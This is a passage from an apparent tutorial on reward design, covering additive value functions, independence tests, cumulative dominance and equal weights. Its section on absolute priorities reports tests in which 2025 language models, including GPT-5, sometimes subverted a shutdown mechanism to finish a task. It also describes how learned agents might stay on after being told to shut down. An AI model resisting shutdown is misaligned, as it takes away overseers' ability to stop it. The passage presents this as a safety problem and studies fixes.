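The first and last trips both have cheapness c₀. By independence, they still tie if both have c₁ instead, so (s₂, c₁, f₀) ~ (s₁, c₁, f₁). Trading a unit of speed for a unit of safety gives

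(s₀, c₂, f₀) ~ (s₁, c₁, f₀) ~ (s₀, c₁, f₁).

The first and last trips share the speed s₀, and replacing it with s₁ in both gives (s₁, c₂, f₀) ~ (s₁, c₁, f₁). Both three-step trips tie with (s₁, c₁, f₁), so they tie with each other. Repeating the argument covers the whole grid of steps, and smaller and smaller steps fill in the levels between grid points.

### When only two attributes matter

With only two attributes, passing the independence test does not guarantee that the ordering can be written as a sum. The only groups to check are the single attributes, so any value function that rises in both attributes passes.

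Suppose a designer cares only about speed and cheapness and likes balanced trips, so that

V = speed + cheapness + the lower of the two.

Speed 3 with cheapness 1 ties with speed 0 and cheapness 5, since both have a value of 5. Speed 0 with cheapness 3 ties with speed 1 and cheapness 1, since both have a value of 3. If V were equivalent to a sum, we could write these ties as equations, add them, and cancel the terms for speed 0 and cheapness 1, which appear on both sides. Speed 3 with cheapness 3 would then tie with speed 1 and cheapness 5. But their values are 9 and 7, so V is not equivalent to a sum.

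The *Thomsen condition* requires that such cancellations always hold. *Double cancellation* is the same requirement with "at least as good as" in place of the ties. Wakker shows that adding the Thomsen condition to the other conditions gives Debreu's result for two attributes. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) uses the hexagon condition, which covers only equally spaced steps like those in the grid above. The paper calls this the weakest condition its authors know of.

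The condition also has a geometric meaning, which Debreu's proof uses. On a graph with speed on one axis and cheapness on the other, a curve can be drawn through each set of equally good trips. If value is a sum, stretching the two axes can make all of these curves parallel straight lines. Debreu credits G. Thomsen with the first theorem on when this is possible, which Thomsen proved for smooth curves.

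Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, translated much of the classical construction into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Their main theorem still assumes double cancellation. They also give an example, which shows that a single sequence of equal steps can't fill a continuous range. It does not establish its intended conclusion, that the other conditions cannot imply double cancellation, because the ranking in it is a sum and every sum satisfies double cancellation.

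### Why finite sets are harder

The proof requires a level of one attribute that exactly matches a step on another. If attributes take only a few levels, there may be no match, and mutual independence no longer guarantees that the ordering can be written as a sum, even with many attributes.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found the best-known counterexample in 1959 while working on probability. According to *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014), Bruno de Finetti had conjectured that any ranking of events by likelihood comes from some set of probabilities if it meets a few simple conditions, including a form of independence. An event is a set of possible states, so we can describe it by answering yes or no for each state. De Finetti's conjecture was therefore also about yes-or-no attributes, with probabilities as the weights, and the counterexample uses five such attributes.

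Suppose a delivery can have five optional extras, each of them good to have. We score them a = 38, b = 7, c = 26, d = 20 and e = 60, and rank all 32 possible sets of extras by their totals. The set {a, b, c} totals 71 and {d, e} totals 80, with no other set in between, so we can swap these two neighbours and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged. The new ranking is still complete and transitive. It also still satisfies independence, which requires that a comparison stay the same when we add the same extra to both sets or remove it from both. The swap doesn't violate this because the two sets have no extra in common to remove and together use all five, leaving none to add.

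Yet no set of weights can produce the new ranking, which includes these four comparisons:

| Better | Worse | Original totals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | {b, c} | 38 and 33 |
| {c, d} | {a, b} | 46 and 45 |
| {b, e} | {a, c} | 67 and 64 |
| {a, b, c} | {d, e} | 71 and 80 (swapped) |

Across the four rows, each column contains a, b and c twice and d and e once, so the two columns have the same total under any weights. But each set on the left is supposed to outweigh the set on its right, which would make the left column's total larger.

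A ranking of a finite set of outcomes can be written as a sum exactly when it is complete and meets the general condition that Bouyssou and Pirlot give. The condition concerns two lists of outcomes in which each level of every attribute appears equally often. If each outcome in the first list is at least as good as its partner in the second, then none may be strictly better. The condition must hold for lists of any length, and no maximum length is enough for all finite sets. For any particular finite set, linear programming can check whether there are attribute values whose sums give the ranking.

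Even a complete finite ranking may not determine the values. In another of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, one attribute has three levels, another has two, and the person ranks all six combinations. The ranking is the same whether the value of the first attribute's middle level is one-third or two-thirds of the way from worst to best.

Real rewards often mix continuous attributes, such as time and cost, with counts and yes-or-no attributes. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that the ordering can still be written as a sum if independence holds and exact matches exist on three of the attributes. Two such attributes are enough under a stronger cancellation condition.

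### What one answer is worth

The previous section showed that a sum ranks no more pairs than the directions do if the designer knows nothing about trade-offs. Once the designer has compared even one trade-off, a sum ranks more pairs because the designer can reuse that comparison elsewhere.

Return to whole-number scores from 0 to 10, with 1,331 possible trips and 885,115 pairs of them. Dominance ranks 286,165 pairs, or 32%. Now the designer answers one question about two trips that both score 8 on safety. The trip with speed 8 and cheapness 6 is better than the one with speed 4 and cheapness 9. How many more pairs this settles depends on what the designer is willing to assume:

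| Assumption | Newly ranked pairs | Share ranked in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directions only | 2,430 | 32.6% |
| A sum of curves of unknown shape | 5,940 | 33.0% |
| A weighted sum of the scores | 79,002 | 41.3% |

With directions alone, the answer implies only that trips at least as good as the winner on every attribute beat trips no better than the loser on any. If the ordering can be written as a sum of curves, the designer can also replace the shared safety score of 8 with any other shared score. But the answer may not hold at other levels of speed and cheapness, where the curves may be steeper or flatter.

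A weighted sum assumes that value changes in a straight line with each attribute. Under that assumption, the answer means that four points of speed outweigh three points of cheapness at any starting levels, and that a gain in speed outweighs a loss of cheapness whenever the gain is at least four-thirds as large. Both conclusions depend on the straight-line assumption, which Debreu's theorem doesn't supply. If the assumption is wrong, even a correct answer produces many wrong rankings.

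### Testing independence with questions

A designer can test for failures of independence. To check whether the tradeoff between speed and cheapness depends on safety, the designer can take the two trips from the start of this section, one faster and one cheaper, and choose between them twice, first with both given a low safety score and then with both given a high one. A reversal is evidence against a sum. Making the same choice both times is weaker evidence for a sum, because one trip may be much better than the other.

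A more sensitive test is to ask the designer exactly how cheap the slower trip would have to be to tie with the faster one. For a designer who values safety × speed + cheapness, the answer is 7 when safety is 1 and 9 when safety is 2. If independence held, the two answers would be equal. But people are less sure about ties than about preferences, as Bouyssou and Pirlot note, and imaginary trips are harder to judge than real ones.

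The answers will also contain mistakes, especially on hard comparisons, as in Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan experiment. A single reversal between two closely matched trips may therefore be a mistake, so the designer should repeat the question before ruling out a sum.

Ten attributes have 1,022 groups, not counting the empty group and the full set, so testing every group would take far too long. A theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968 greatly reduces the number of tests. Suppose two groups overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of the attributes outside it. Under conditions similar to Debreu's, their union, their overlap, the part of each outside the other, and those two parts combined are also independent.

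For the delivery vehicle, we only need to test two pairs for independence: speed with cheapness, and cheapness with safety. If both are independent, the theorem implies that speed with safety and each attribute alone are too. In general, n attributes require testing only a chain of n − 1 overlapping pairs, so ten attributes need nine tests instead of 1,022. The theorem also implies that a three-attribute ranking that isn't a sum can have at most one independent pair, as in the example of safety × speed + cheapness.

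The designer can also skip the separate tests, collect ordinary comparisons between trips, and use linear programming to look for a sum that fits them all. If no sum fits, Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest that the program may approximate the curves too coarsely, some answers may be mistakes, or the preferences may not be additive. In the last case, choosing different attributes sometimes restores independence.

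### When independence fails

If the designer can't think of better attributes, they can let some attributes interact. The simplest way is to add or subtract value for particular combinations. For yes-or-no attributes, *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) calls a model *k-additive* if it has a separate parameter for every combination of up to k attributes. A 1-additive model is an ordinary sum, and a 2-additive model adds one parameter for each pair. A model with a parameter for every combination can represent any ranking, but the number of parameters soon becomes unmanageable as attributes are added.

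| Yes-or-no attributes | Sum | With pairs | With all combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |

Interactions also make directions harder to enforce. In one of Gilbert and colleagues' examples, three attributes add 1, 2 and 3 to the total, but having all three together subtracts 10. Adding the first attribute to the other two changes the total from 5 to −4, even though its own parameter is positive. To keep an attribute's direction, the designer has to make sure that adding it never lowers the total, whichever other attributes are present.

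Under *generalized additive independence*, the value is a sum over groups of attributes, so the designer can include only the interactions needed. The groups may overlap. For example, one table could give values for speed and safety, and another for safety and cheapness. With 11 levels per attribute, these two tables have 242 entries, compared with 33 for an ordinary sum and 1,331 for a list of all trips. The designer who values safety × speed + cheapness needs only 132 entries, 121 for safety with speed and 11 for cheapness.

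The entries in overlapping tables do not mean much on their own. Braziunas and Boutilier show that one can move value from one table to another through a shared attribute. If the designer subtracts 5 from every high-safety entry in the first table and adds 5 to every high-safety entry in the second, each trip's total stays the same. But a pair of entries in the first table that was 10 for high safety and 5 for low safety becomes 5 and 5, and a second such step makes it 0 and 5. A question about one table in isolation therefore has no definite answer, so the designer has to ask about the value of combinations with the neighbouring attributes held at stated levels.

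The balanced designer from the two-attribute case needs a different model, in which the lower of the two scores counts double. Each trip then gets one of two weighted sums, depending on which score is lower, which is a simple case of the *Choquet integral*. Such models require the designer to say whether a 6 on speed is higher than a 5 on cheapness. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that this comparison is often unnatural for attributes of different kinds. They considered the conditions for using these models an open question. *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015) later established those conditions for two attributes.

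Analysts often keep the sum anyway. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, discuss a similar problem for gambles, where a model that assumes independence only for single attributes needs 2ⁿ − 1 constants. They have the impression that analysts usually assume full independence, even when the evidence is against it. That may be the better choice if the interactions are small, but a designer should at least know which interactions the sum leaves out.

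Cause and effect can suggest where to look for interactions. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, gives the example of an antibiotic that relieves symptoms but may cause an adverse reaction, especially in patients with a certain risk factor. The value of giving the drug depends on the risk factor, but not once we know whether the symptoms improved and whether the patient had a reaction. In general, once a variable's direct effects are fixed, what it adds to the total value should not depend on other variables, apart from its own causes. Vassend proves that this rule holds exactly when total value can be written as a sum with one term per variable, each involving only that variable and its direct effects. With 20 yes-or-no variables that have at most three direct effects each, specifying total value this way takes at most 320 questions instead of about a million.

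The rule works only if the causal diagram includes every shared effect. If it leaves out the adverse reaction, the drug and the risk factor will seem to interact for no reason. The rule is also a claim about which preferences are reasonable, and Vassend does not test it on people. Someone may simply like two things together. Adding "enjoyment of the combination" to the diagram as a shared effect could explain this, but then the diagram would be based on the preference and couldn't help to predict it. The rule is more useful for a delivery vehicle, where speed and icy roads interact through crashes. A designer who adds crashes as an attribute may find that much of the interaction disappears.

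Gilbert and colleagues instead look for interactions in the comparisons a person has already made. Their program finds the simplest models that fit, preferring interactions among fewer attributes and then fewer parameters. It combines these models and predicts a preference only if every set of values that fits the comparisons implies the same preference. This avoids arbitrary predictions, which can arise even in an ordinary sum. For example, if a person has only ranked four attributes from least to most valuable, values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. With the first set, the least and most valuable attributes together are worth more than the middle two (6 to 5), but with the second they are worth less (6 to 7).

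In tests of the method, simulated people sorted up to 25 of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no attributes into ranked tiers. The method made fewer predictions than two methods that each use a single fitted model, but a larger share of its predictions were correct. When the method had to add an interaction, it made fewer predictions for a while, because more sets of values fitted the same answers.

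## What a ranking of the attributes adds

A designer who can't put numbers on the weights can often still say which attributes matter more. Suppose the designer of the delivery vehicle values trips by a weighted sum, keeps the three scales from 0 to 10, and gives safety at least as much weight as speed, and speed at least as much as cheapness:

w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0.

If the designer ranks safety first, speed second and cheapness third, a point of safety is worth at least as much as a point of speed, which is worth at least as much as a point of cheapness. Like the weights, the ranking depends on each attribute's scale. If the designer scored cheapness from 0 to 20 instead, the same ranking would be a weaker claim and would order fewer pairs.

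### Cumulative dominance

Trip A is one point safer and four points faster than trip D, but scores three points lower on cheapness. A point of speed is worth at least as much as a point of cheapness, so three of A's four extra points of speed make up for its higher cost. A is therefore better than D, whatever the exact weights.

To apply this reasoning to any pair of outcomes, we list the attributes from heaviest to lightest and add up each outcome's scores one attribute at a time. One outcome *cumulatively dominates* another if its running total is at least as high as the other's after each attribute.

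| Trip | Safety | Safety + speed | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 17 | 23 |
| B | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| D | 8 | 12 | 21 |

A has the highest total in every column, so it is the best of the four trips. D matches or beats B in every column. C is behind both B and D on safety but ahead of them on safety plus speed, so we can't rank C against either. From the signs alone, we could rank only A over B. Ranking the weights also lets us rank A over C, A over D and D over B.

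Kirkwood and Sarin (1985), in *Ranking with Partial Information*, derived conditions for ranking a pair when the weights are only partly known, and used them to compare materials for nuclear waste containers. For ranked weights, Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, give a short proof that cumulative dominance is exactly the right test. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the leads of outcome x over outcome y on the three attributes, and let D₁ = d₁, D₂ = d₁ + d₂ and D₃ = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ be their running totals. Rearranging the weighted sum, a step called summation by parts, gives

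V(x) − V(y) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = (w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + w₃D₃.

The ranking makes w₁ − w₂, w₂ − w₃ and w₃ all zero or positive. If no running total is negative, the expression can't be negative, so x is at least as good as y. For A against D, the leads are 1, 4 and −3, and the running totals are 1, 5 and 2. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the difference is 1 + 5 + 2 = 8, which matches the difference between the earlier totals, 49 and 41.

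For the converse, suppose one running total is negative, say D₂. The designer's ranking allows weights of ½, ½ and 0, which make the difference D₂/2, so y is better. If a different total is negative, the same argument works with equal weights on the attributes up to that point and zero on the rest. The proof is the same for any number of attributes.

The weights in this last step are the corners of the *weight region*, the set of all weights that agree with the designer's statements. Only ratios matter, so we can scale the weights to add up to 1. The region is then a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and every allowed set of weights is a mixture of the three. For example, weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 are one-sixth of the first corner, one-third of the second and half of the third. The difference in value between two trips is the same mixture of their differences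 at the corners, so a trip that is at least as good as another at all three corners is at least as good throughout the region. A trip's value at the three corners is the average of its first one, two and three scores respectively, so checking the corners is the same as comparing the running totals.

The corners also give the largest possible loss from a wrong choice. If trip A is unavailable, D is at least as good as B, but C might be better than D. C can beat D by at most one point on the 0-to-10 scale, at the corner (½, ½, 0), while D can beat C by up to three points, at (1, 0, 0). A designer who can't say more about the weights risks less by choosing D.

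Even part of the ranking can be useful. Suppose the designer is sure only that cheapness has the lowest weight. Baucells and colleagues show that x must then lead or tie on safety, on speed, and on the total of all three. A passes this test against D, but the other two new rankings no longer follow. If the designer is instead sure only that safety has the highest weight, A still beats C, and D is still at least as good as B, but A no longer has to beat D.

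### How many more pairs a ranking settles

For trips with whole-number scores, ranking the weights raises the share of settled pairs from 32% to 69%. The single trade-off question in the previous section raised it only to 41%, but the ranking consists of two statements.

The ranking helps even more when there are many attributes. Draw two outcomes at random, with n independent attributes whose scores all follow the same continuous distribution. The running totals D₁, D₂ and so on then form a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down. A theorem that Erik Sparre Andersen proved in the 1950s gives the chance that such a walk stays above zero for n steps, and it is the same for every distribution. Doubling it, because either outcome may be the one ahead, gives

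share of pairs ranked = 2 × C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ,

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For two attributes this is 2 × 6/16 = 3/4.

| Attributes | Signs only | Signs and a ranking of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 6% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 25% |

With the signs alone, adding one attribute halves the share of pairs that can be ordered. The number of attributes has to roughly quadruple to halve that share when the weights are also ranked, because a lead on a heavier attribute can make up for a deficit on a lighter one, so a single deficit no longer always leaves the pair undecided.

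### Counting the orders that remain

Counting the complete rankings that remain possible is another way to measure what the designer knows. Suppose each trip is safe or not, fast or not, and cheap or not. There are then eight kinds of trip, and 8! = 40,320 ways to rank them without ties. The table shows how many of these rankings remain possible as the designer adds each piece of knowledge to the ones above it.

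| What the designer knows | Three attributes | Four attributes | Five attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40,320 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10³⁵ |
| The signs | 48 | 1,680,384 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| The ordering is a weighted sum | 12 | 336 | 61,920 |
| The ranking of the weights | 2 | 14 | 516 |

The three-attribute column is small enough to work out by hand. One possible order for the trips with just one good feature is safe above fast and fast above cheap. Given the signs, a fast and cheap trip must then rank above one that is only fast, and the other two-feature trips must rank above one that is only safe. If the fast and cheap trip ranks below the one that is only safe, the other two combinations can come in either order, which gives two rankings. If it ranks above, all three combinations can come in any order, which gives six. That makes eight rankings for each of the six ways to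 order the single features, or 48 in total.

In a weighted sum, any feature that two trips share cancels out. A safe and fast trip must therefore rank above a safe and cheap one, because fast ranks above cheap, and a safe and cheap trip must rank above a fast and cheap one, because safe ranks above fast. This leaves one ranking in each of the two cases, or 12 across all six orders of the single features. Ranking the weights selects one of the six orders, which leaves two rankings. They differ only on whether a safe trip is better than a fast and cheap one, so one more question would complete the ranking.

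Several independent counts agree with the table. Kepley, Zhang and Mischaikow (2020), in *Computing linear extensions for polynomial posets subject to algebraic constraints*, needed the same numbers to study gene regulation and also found 48 and 12 for three attributes. They found 20 when the value is calculated by adding two attributes and multiplying the sum by the third, so even that interaction excludes more than half of the rankings that the signs allow. The larger numbers in the row for signs come from Madore's *Number of total orders extending inclusion on P({1,...,n})*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The last row appears in the OEIS entry *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements* and in a table in Maclagan's (1999) *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*.

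Maclagan also counted all the rankings that satisfy independence, whether or not a weighted sum can produce them. Once the single attributes are ranked, four attributes have 14 such rankings, all of them weighted sums. Five attributes have 546, of which 30 are not weighted sums, like the counterexample in the previous section. For seven attributes, only 38% of the 560 million independent rankings are weighted sums. A designer who moves from independence to a weighted sum therefore assumes more as the number of yes-or-no attributes grows.

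As attributes are added, a ranking of the weights also leaves more possible rankings of the outcomes. With five attributes, 516 remain. Each further comparison between two outcomes can at best halve the number remaining, so a designer may need ten or more comparisons to reach a single ranking.

### How often cumulative dominance occurs in practice

The random model assumes independent attributes, but real attributes are often correlated. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, examined 51 real data sets on subjects from medicine to sports, each with 3 to 21 attributes. The task was to predict which of two objects scores higher on something unobserved, such as which house will bring a better return. Şimşek rescaled every attribute to the range 0 to 1, fitted a weighted sum to predict the answer, and checked how many pairs could be decided from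 the signs and order of the weights, without knowing their values.

| | Original data | Data reduced to yes-or-no attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs settled by dominance | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs settled by cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |

These figures are averages over the data sets. Results on the original data varied widely, with cumulative dominance settling only 11% of pairs in one data set and 94% in another. The yes-or-no figures look better partly because reducing the data makes more objects identical, and identical pairs count as settled.

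Şimşek also found that a rule that picked the cumulatively dominant object where there was one, and guessed otherwise, was on average 91% as accurate as the full weighted sum on the original data. The same rule with ordinary dominance was 77% as accurate. Guessing on every pair would be about 63% as accurate, because the full sum was right only 79% of the time, so ordinary dominance improved on guessing by about 14 points and the ranking added about another 14. However, the signs and the ranking came from the fitted model, and a designer would have to get both right without it.

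Accepting a small risk of error can settle more pairs. If nine of ten attributes favour one object, the weighted sum will very probably favour it too. Şimşek estimated this probability by treating the size of each weighted difference as random, and counted a pair as settled when the estimate reached 99%. With ranked weights, this raised the share of settled pairs in the original data from 58% to 74%, with an error rate close to the intended 1%.

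Baucells and colleagues explain why cumulative dominance settles more choices when attributes are yes-or-no than when scores are continuous. In their simplest model, each option has each attribute with the same probability, independently of the others. With two options, ten attributes and even odds, dominance settles the choice 11% of the time and cumulative dominance 67% of the time, compared with 35% for cumulative dominance with continuous scores. The two options tie on about half of the attributes, and a deficit on any one attribute is at most one point, so a lead on one more heavily weighted attribute is enough to offset it. Cumulative dominance is even more likely when most options have most of the attributes, or when the attributes are strongly correlated.

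With more than two options, a ranking of the attributes identifies the best one only if that option cumulatively dominates all the others. This becomes less likely as the first few options are added, because it may be that neither the new option nor the current best dominates the other. It then becomes more likely, because in a large enough set some option will have nearly every attribute. *Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?* (2013) reports the same U-shaped pattern in how often simple rules choose correctly.

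When no option has the highest running total at every step, Baucells and colleagues bound the loss from choosing the option that leads for the most steps. If scores run from 0 to 1, weights add up to 1, and that option leads or ties for the first r of k attributes, choosing it loses at most (k − r)/k compared with the best choice. For example, suppose one trip is safe but neither fast nor cheap, and another is fast and cheap but not safe. The safe trip leads or ties for the first two of the three running totals, so choosing it loses at most one-third, which happens when all three weights are equal. Choosing the other trip could lose nearly 1 if safety has almost all the weight.

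Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Garcia (2014), in *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice*, found that a cumulatively dominant option is common in most choice problems with yes-or-no attributes, but exists in only a minority of those with continuous ones. They also proved that, with yes-or-no attributes, a cumulatively dominant option still has the highest value when the value function includes products of attributes as well as a weighted sum. With continuous attributes this is not guaranteed, but it was almost always true in their simulations.

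A reward designer who works with times, distances and costs is closer to the continuous case, so a ranking of the weights will probably leave many pairs unordered. Ranking the attributes is still a good first step because it takes only n − 1 statements. The next section covers ways to turn the ranking into numerical weights, and a later one applies cumulative dominance to Tetris.

### When one attribute outweighs all the rest

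The last open question about the yes-or-no trips was whether being safe is better than being fast and cheap together. If it is, safety outweighs everything else combined. Weights are *noncompensatory* when each one is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, as with 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. With yes-or-no attributes, such weights give a lexicographic order, in which the option that is better on the heaviest attribute where the two differ ranks higher.

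Whole-number scores from 0 to 10 need much more extreme weights, such as the 121, 11 and 1 from the first section, and with continuous scores no weights are extreme enough.

Şimşek found that real weights are seldom this extreme. In the yes-or-no data, an average of 17% of the fitted models had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 of the 51 data sets almost none did. Yet choosing by the heaviest attribute on which two objects differed matched choosing by the full sum for 93% of pairs in the yes-or-no data and 83% in the original data. The two methods usually agree because too few of the lighter attributes favor the other object to change the result.

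Using a lexicographic order for everything would rank every pair without numerical weights. For the delivery vehicle, it gives A, D, B, C. But it would also rank a trip scoring (9, 0, 0) above one scoring (8, 10, 10). Although such pairs may be rare in a data set, an agent that searches for high-scoring behaviour could well find them.

Some priorities are meant to be absolute, though. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an agent's obedience to a shutdown instruction is one of them. They cite tests in which leading language models of 2025, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

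They describe each option by whether the agent shuts down and which task it completes. As with the wine in the dinner example, the direction of the first attribute depends on context. Shutting down is better if the person has asked for it, and worse otherwise. They assume that preferences over shutdown and over tasks are independent once the instruction is fixed, so the value is a sum of two terms. Independence is enough to give this sum, even with only two attributes, because one of them is yes-or-no. The designer can then add a bonus for obedience larger than any difference in value between tasks.

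Benavoli and colleagues argue that an agent is unlikely to learn this structure from people's choices. If the training data leave out whether the person asked for a shutdown, the agent learns only which choice was more common. It will then try to shut down when nobody wants it to, or to stay on after someone has asked it to shut down. If the data include the instruction but too few examples, the agent may learn to obey during some tasks and not others. They therefore recommend building the priority into the agent and having it learn only the values of the tasks.

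A fixed bonus for obedience would still fail if enough tasks were at stake. Suppose obedience earns 100 and each task earns 10. An agent that can complete eleven more tasks by ignoring the instruction gains 110 and loses only 100. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but then every obedient option would have the same infinite total, and the agent could not choose between tasks. The lexicographic solution is to score obedience and tasks separately, compare obedience first, and compare tasks only if obedience is equal. Such preferences are called *non-Archimedean* because no number of lower-level gains adds up to one higher-level gain.

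Benavoli and colleagues argue for what the values should look like and leave how to implement them to future work. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes a single number, so a designer can't simply give it two. Absolute priorities are also hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Every drive has some probability of killing someone, so an agent that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all. Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

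### Leaving pairs open

The same paper also argues against forcing people to rank pairs that they can't compare. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and usually require people to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has two competing values and, when forced to choose, combines them using a weight that varies slightly each time. The person always makes the same choice when one option is better on both values, but may choose differently when asked again about a pair that involves a trade-off.

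The delivery vehicle's designer could behave this way. If the weights vary around 3, 2 and 1 but stay in the same order, the designer will always choose A over D. With weights of exactly 3, 2 and 1, B scores 37 and C scores 36, so a small change in the weights can reverse that choice. An agent that learns from these answers would treat the reversals as mistakes, although the designer just hasn't settled on exact weights.

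This matters if the agent can either act on its own or let a person decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent never has a reason to let an error-prone person decide if it learns only a single best estimate of that person's values, with no measure of its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, only agents that tracked their uncertainty ever let the person decide.

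The proposed remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable, and to have the agent learn several value functions instead of one. The agent then acts on its own only when all of them agree, so it has to ask more often. With ten independent, continuous attributes and ranked weights, about 65% of pairs would still be undecided.

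## Equal weights and other stand-ins for missing weights

If a ranking of ten attributes leaves 65% of pairs open, an agent that asks a person about each open pair will ask most of the time. The usual alternative is to choose one set of weights that fits what the designer has said and treat those weights as the true ones. The simplest choice is to weight every attribute equally. For the delivery vehicle, this gives A 23 points, D 21, B 18 and C 17, which is the same order that weights of 3, 2 and 1 give.

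To make the scales comparable, designers usually *standardize* each directed attribute by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. One unit is then one standard deviation on every attribute. Across the four trips, the standard deviation is about 1.5 for safety and 2.1 for speed, so equal weights on standardized scores make a point of safety worth 1.4 points of speed. The order is still A, D, B, C. However, the exchange rate now depends on which trips are in the sample. Adding a few very dangerous trips would widen the spread of safety scores and make each point of safety count for less, although the designer's preferences haven't changed. (Swing weighting, which the next section covers, avoids this by tying each weight to a stated range.)

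### Equal weights against experts

Equal weights gained acceptance through research on prediction. By 1970, psychologists knew that a weighted sum fitted to an expert's own judgments often predicted outcomes better than the expert did. Dawes had argued that this was because the fitted sum keeps the expert's valid principles and removes the effects of boredom, headaches and fatigue. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) tested this explanation by comparing the fitted sums with 10,000 sums per data set whose weights had the right signs but random sizes. If the experts' principles mattered, the random sums should have done worse. On average they did about as well or better, and equal weights did better still.

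Dawes and Corrigan published the results in 1974. The following table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes that Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

| Prediction | Judges | Sum fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
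| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the first row, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 psychiatric patients, each with 11 scores from a personality test. The next two rows use the same 90 graduate students, so they are not independent evidence. In the last row, the judge was the committee that had admitted the students.

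Dawes calls a weighted sum *improper* if its weights weren't chosen to fit the outcome as well as possible. The equally weighted sum must correlate with the outcome at least as well as randomly weighted sums typically do, because it is the average of all those sums. If many predictions each correlate positively with an outcome, their average correlates with it at least as well as they typically do, because their errors partly cancel.

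It is more surprising that equal weights beat regression, which does fit the outcome, in three rows out of four. Regression weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 cases per attribute, and the Illinois data had nine. With 861 patients, regression was clearly better. (A learner can also start near equal weights and move away from them as data accumulate, as Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) propose in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*.)

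In a fifth data set, the attributes interact. Experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. Each attribute's contribution therefore depends on the other two, yet an equally weighted sum of the attributes correlated 0.97 with the values. The people who had to learn the values by trial and error reached a correlation of 0.84.

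*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives a general reason why equal weights do so well. Suppose the attributes are standardized and uncorrelated, and each true coefficient is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If we use 0.5 for all of them, an error of e in a coefficient loses e² of the outcome's variance. Wainer put the expected loss at less than k/96 for k attributes, but the correct value is k/48, because e² averages 1/48 over this range. For three attributes, that is about 6% of the variance, which is still small. However, the theorem assumes that no attribute matters more than three times as much as another.

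Einhorn and Hogarth argued for equal weights in 1975, partly because such weights need no data and unusual cases can't distort them. Wainer notes that Einhorn and Hogarth would still abandon equal weights once a large sample showed that the true weights differ.

A reward designer usually has no outcome to fit the weights to. Dawes recommends improper sums for this situation too, such as when a department wants to admit students who will flourish over the next 20 years but has no data on that. Test scores and grades both partly measure academic ability, so they tend to rise together and their weights matter little. Safety and cheapness do not measure the same thing, so their weights may matter more.

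### How closely equal weights match the true ones

The effect of correlation can be calculated exactly if every pair of attributes has the same correlation r. Let x₁ to xₖ be standardized attributes, each with variance 1. Let E be their plain sum, and let W be the sum with the true weights w₁ to wₖ, which add up to 1. Write

c = 1 + (k − 1)r and q = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ².

Each attribute has a covariance of 1 with itself and r with each of the other k − 1, so its covariance with E is c. Adding up over the attributes gives:

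- The variance of E is kc.
- The covariance of E and W is c, because the weights add up to 1.
- The variance of W is q + r(1 − q), where q comes from the squared terms and r(1 − q) from the cross terms.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation of E and W = √( c / (k × [q + r(1 − q)]) ).

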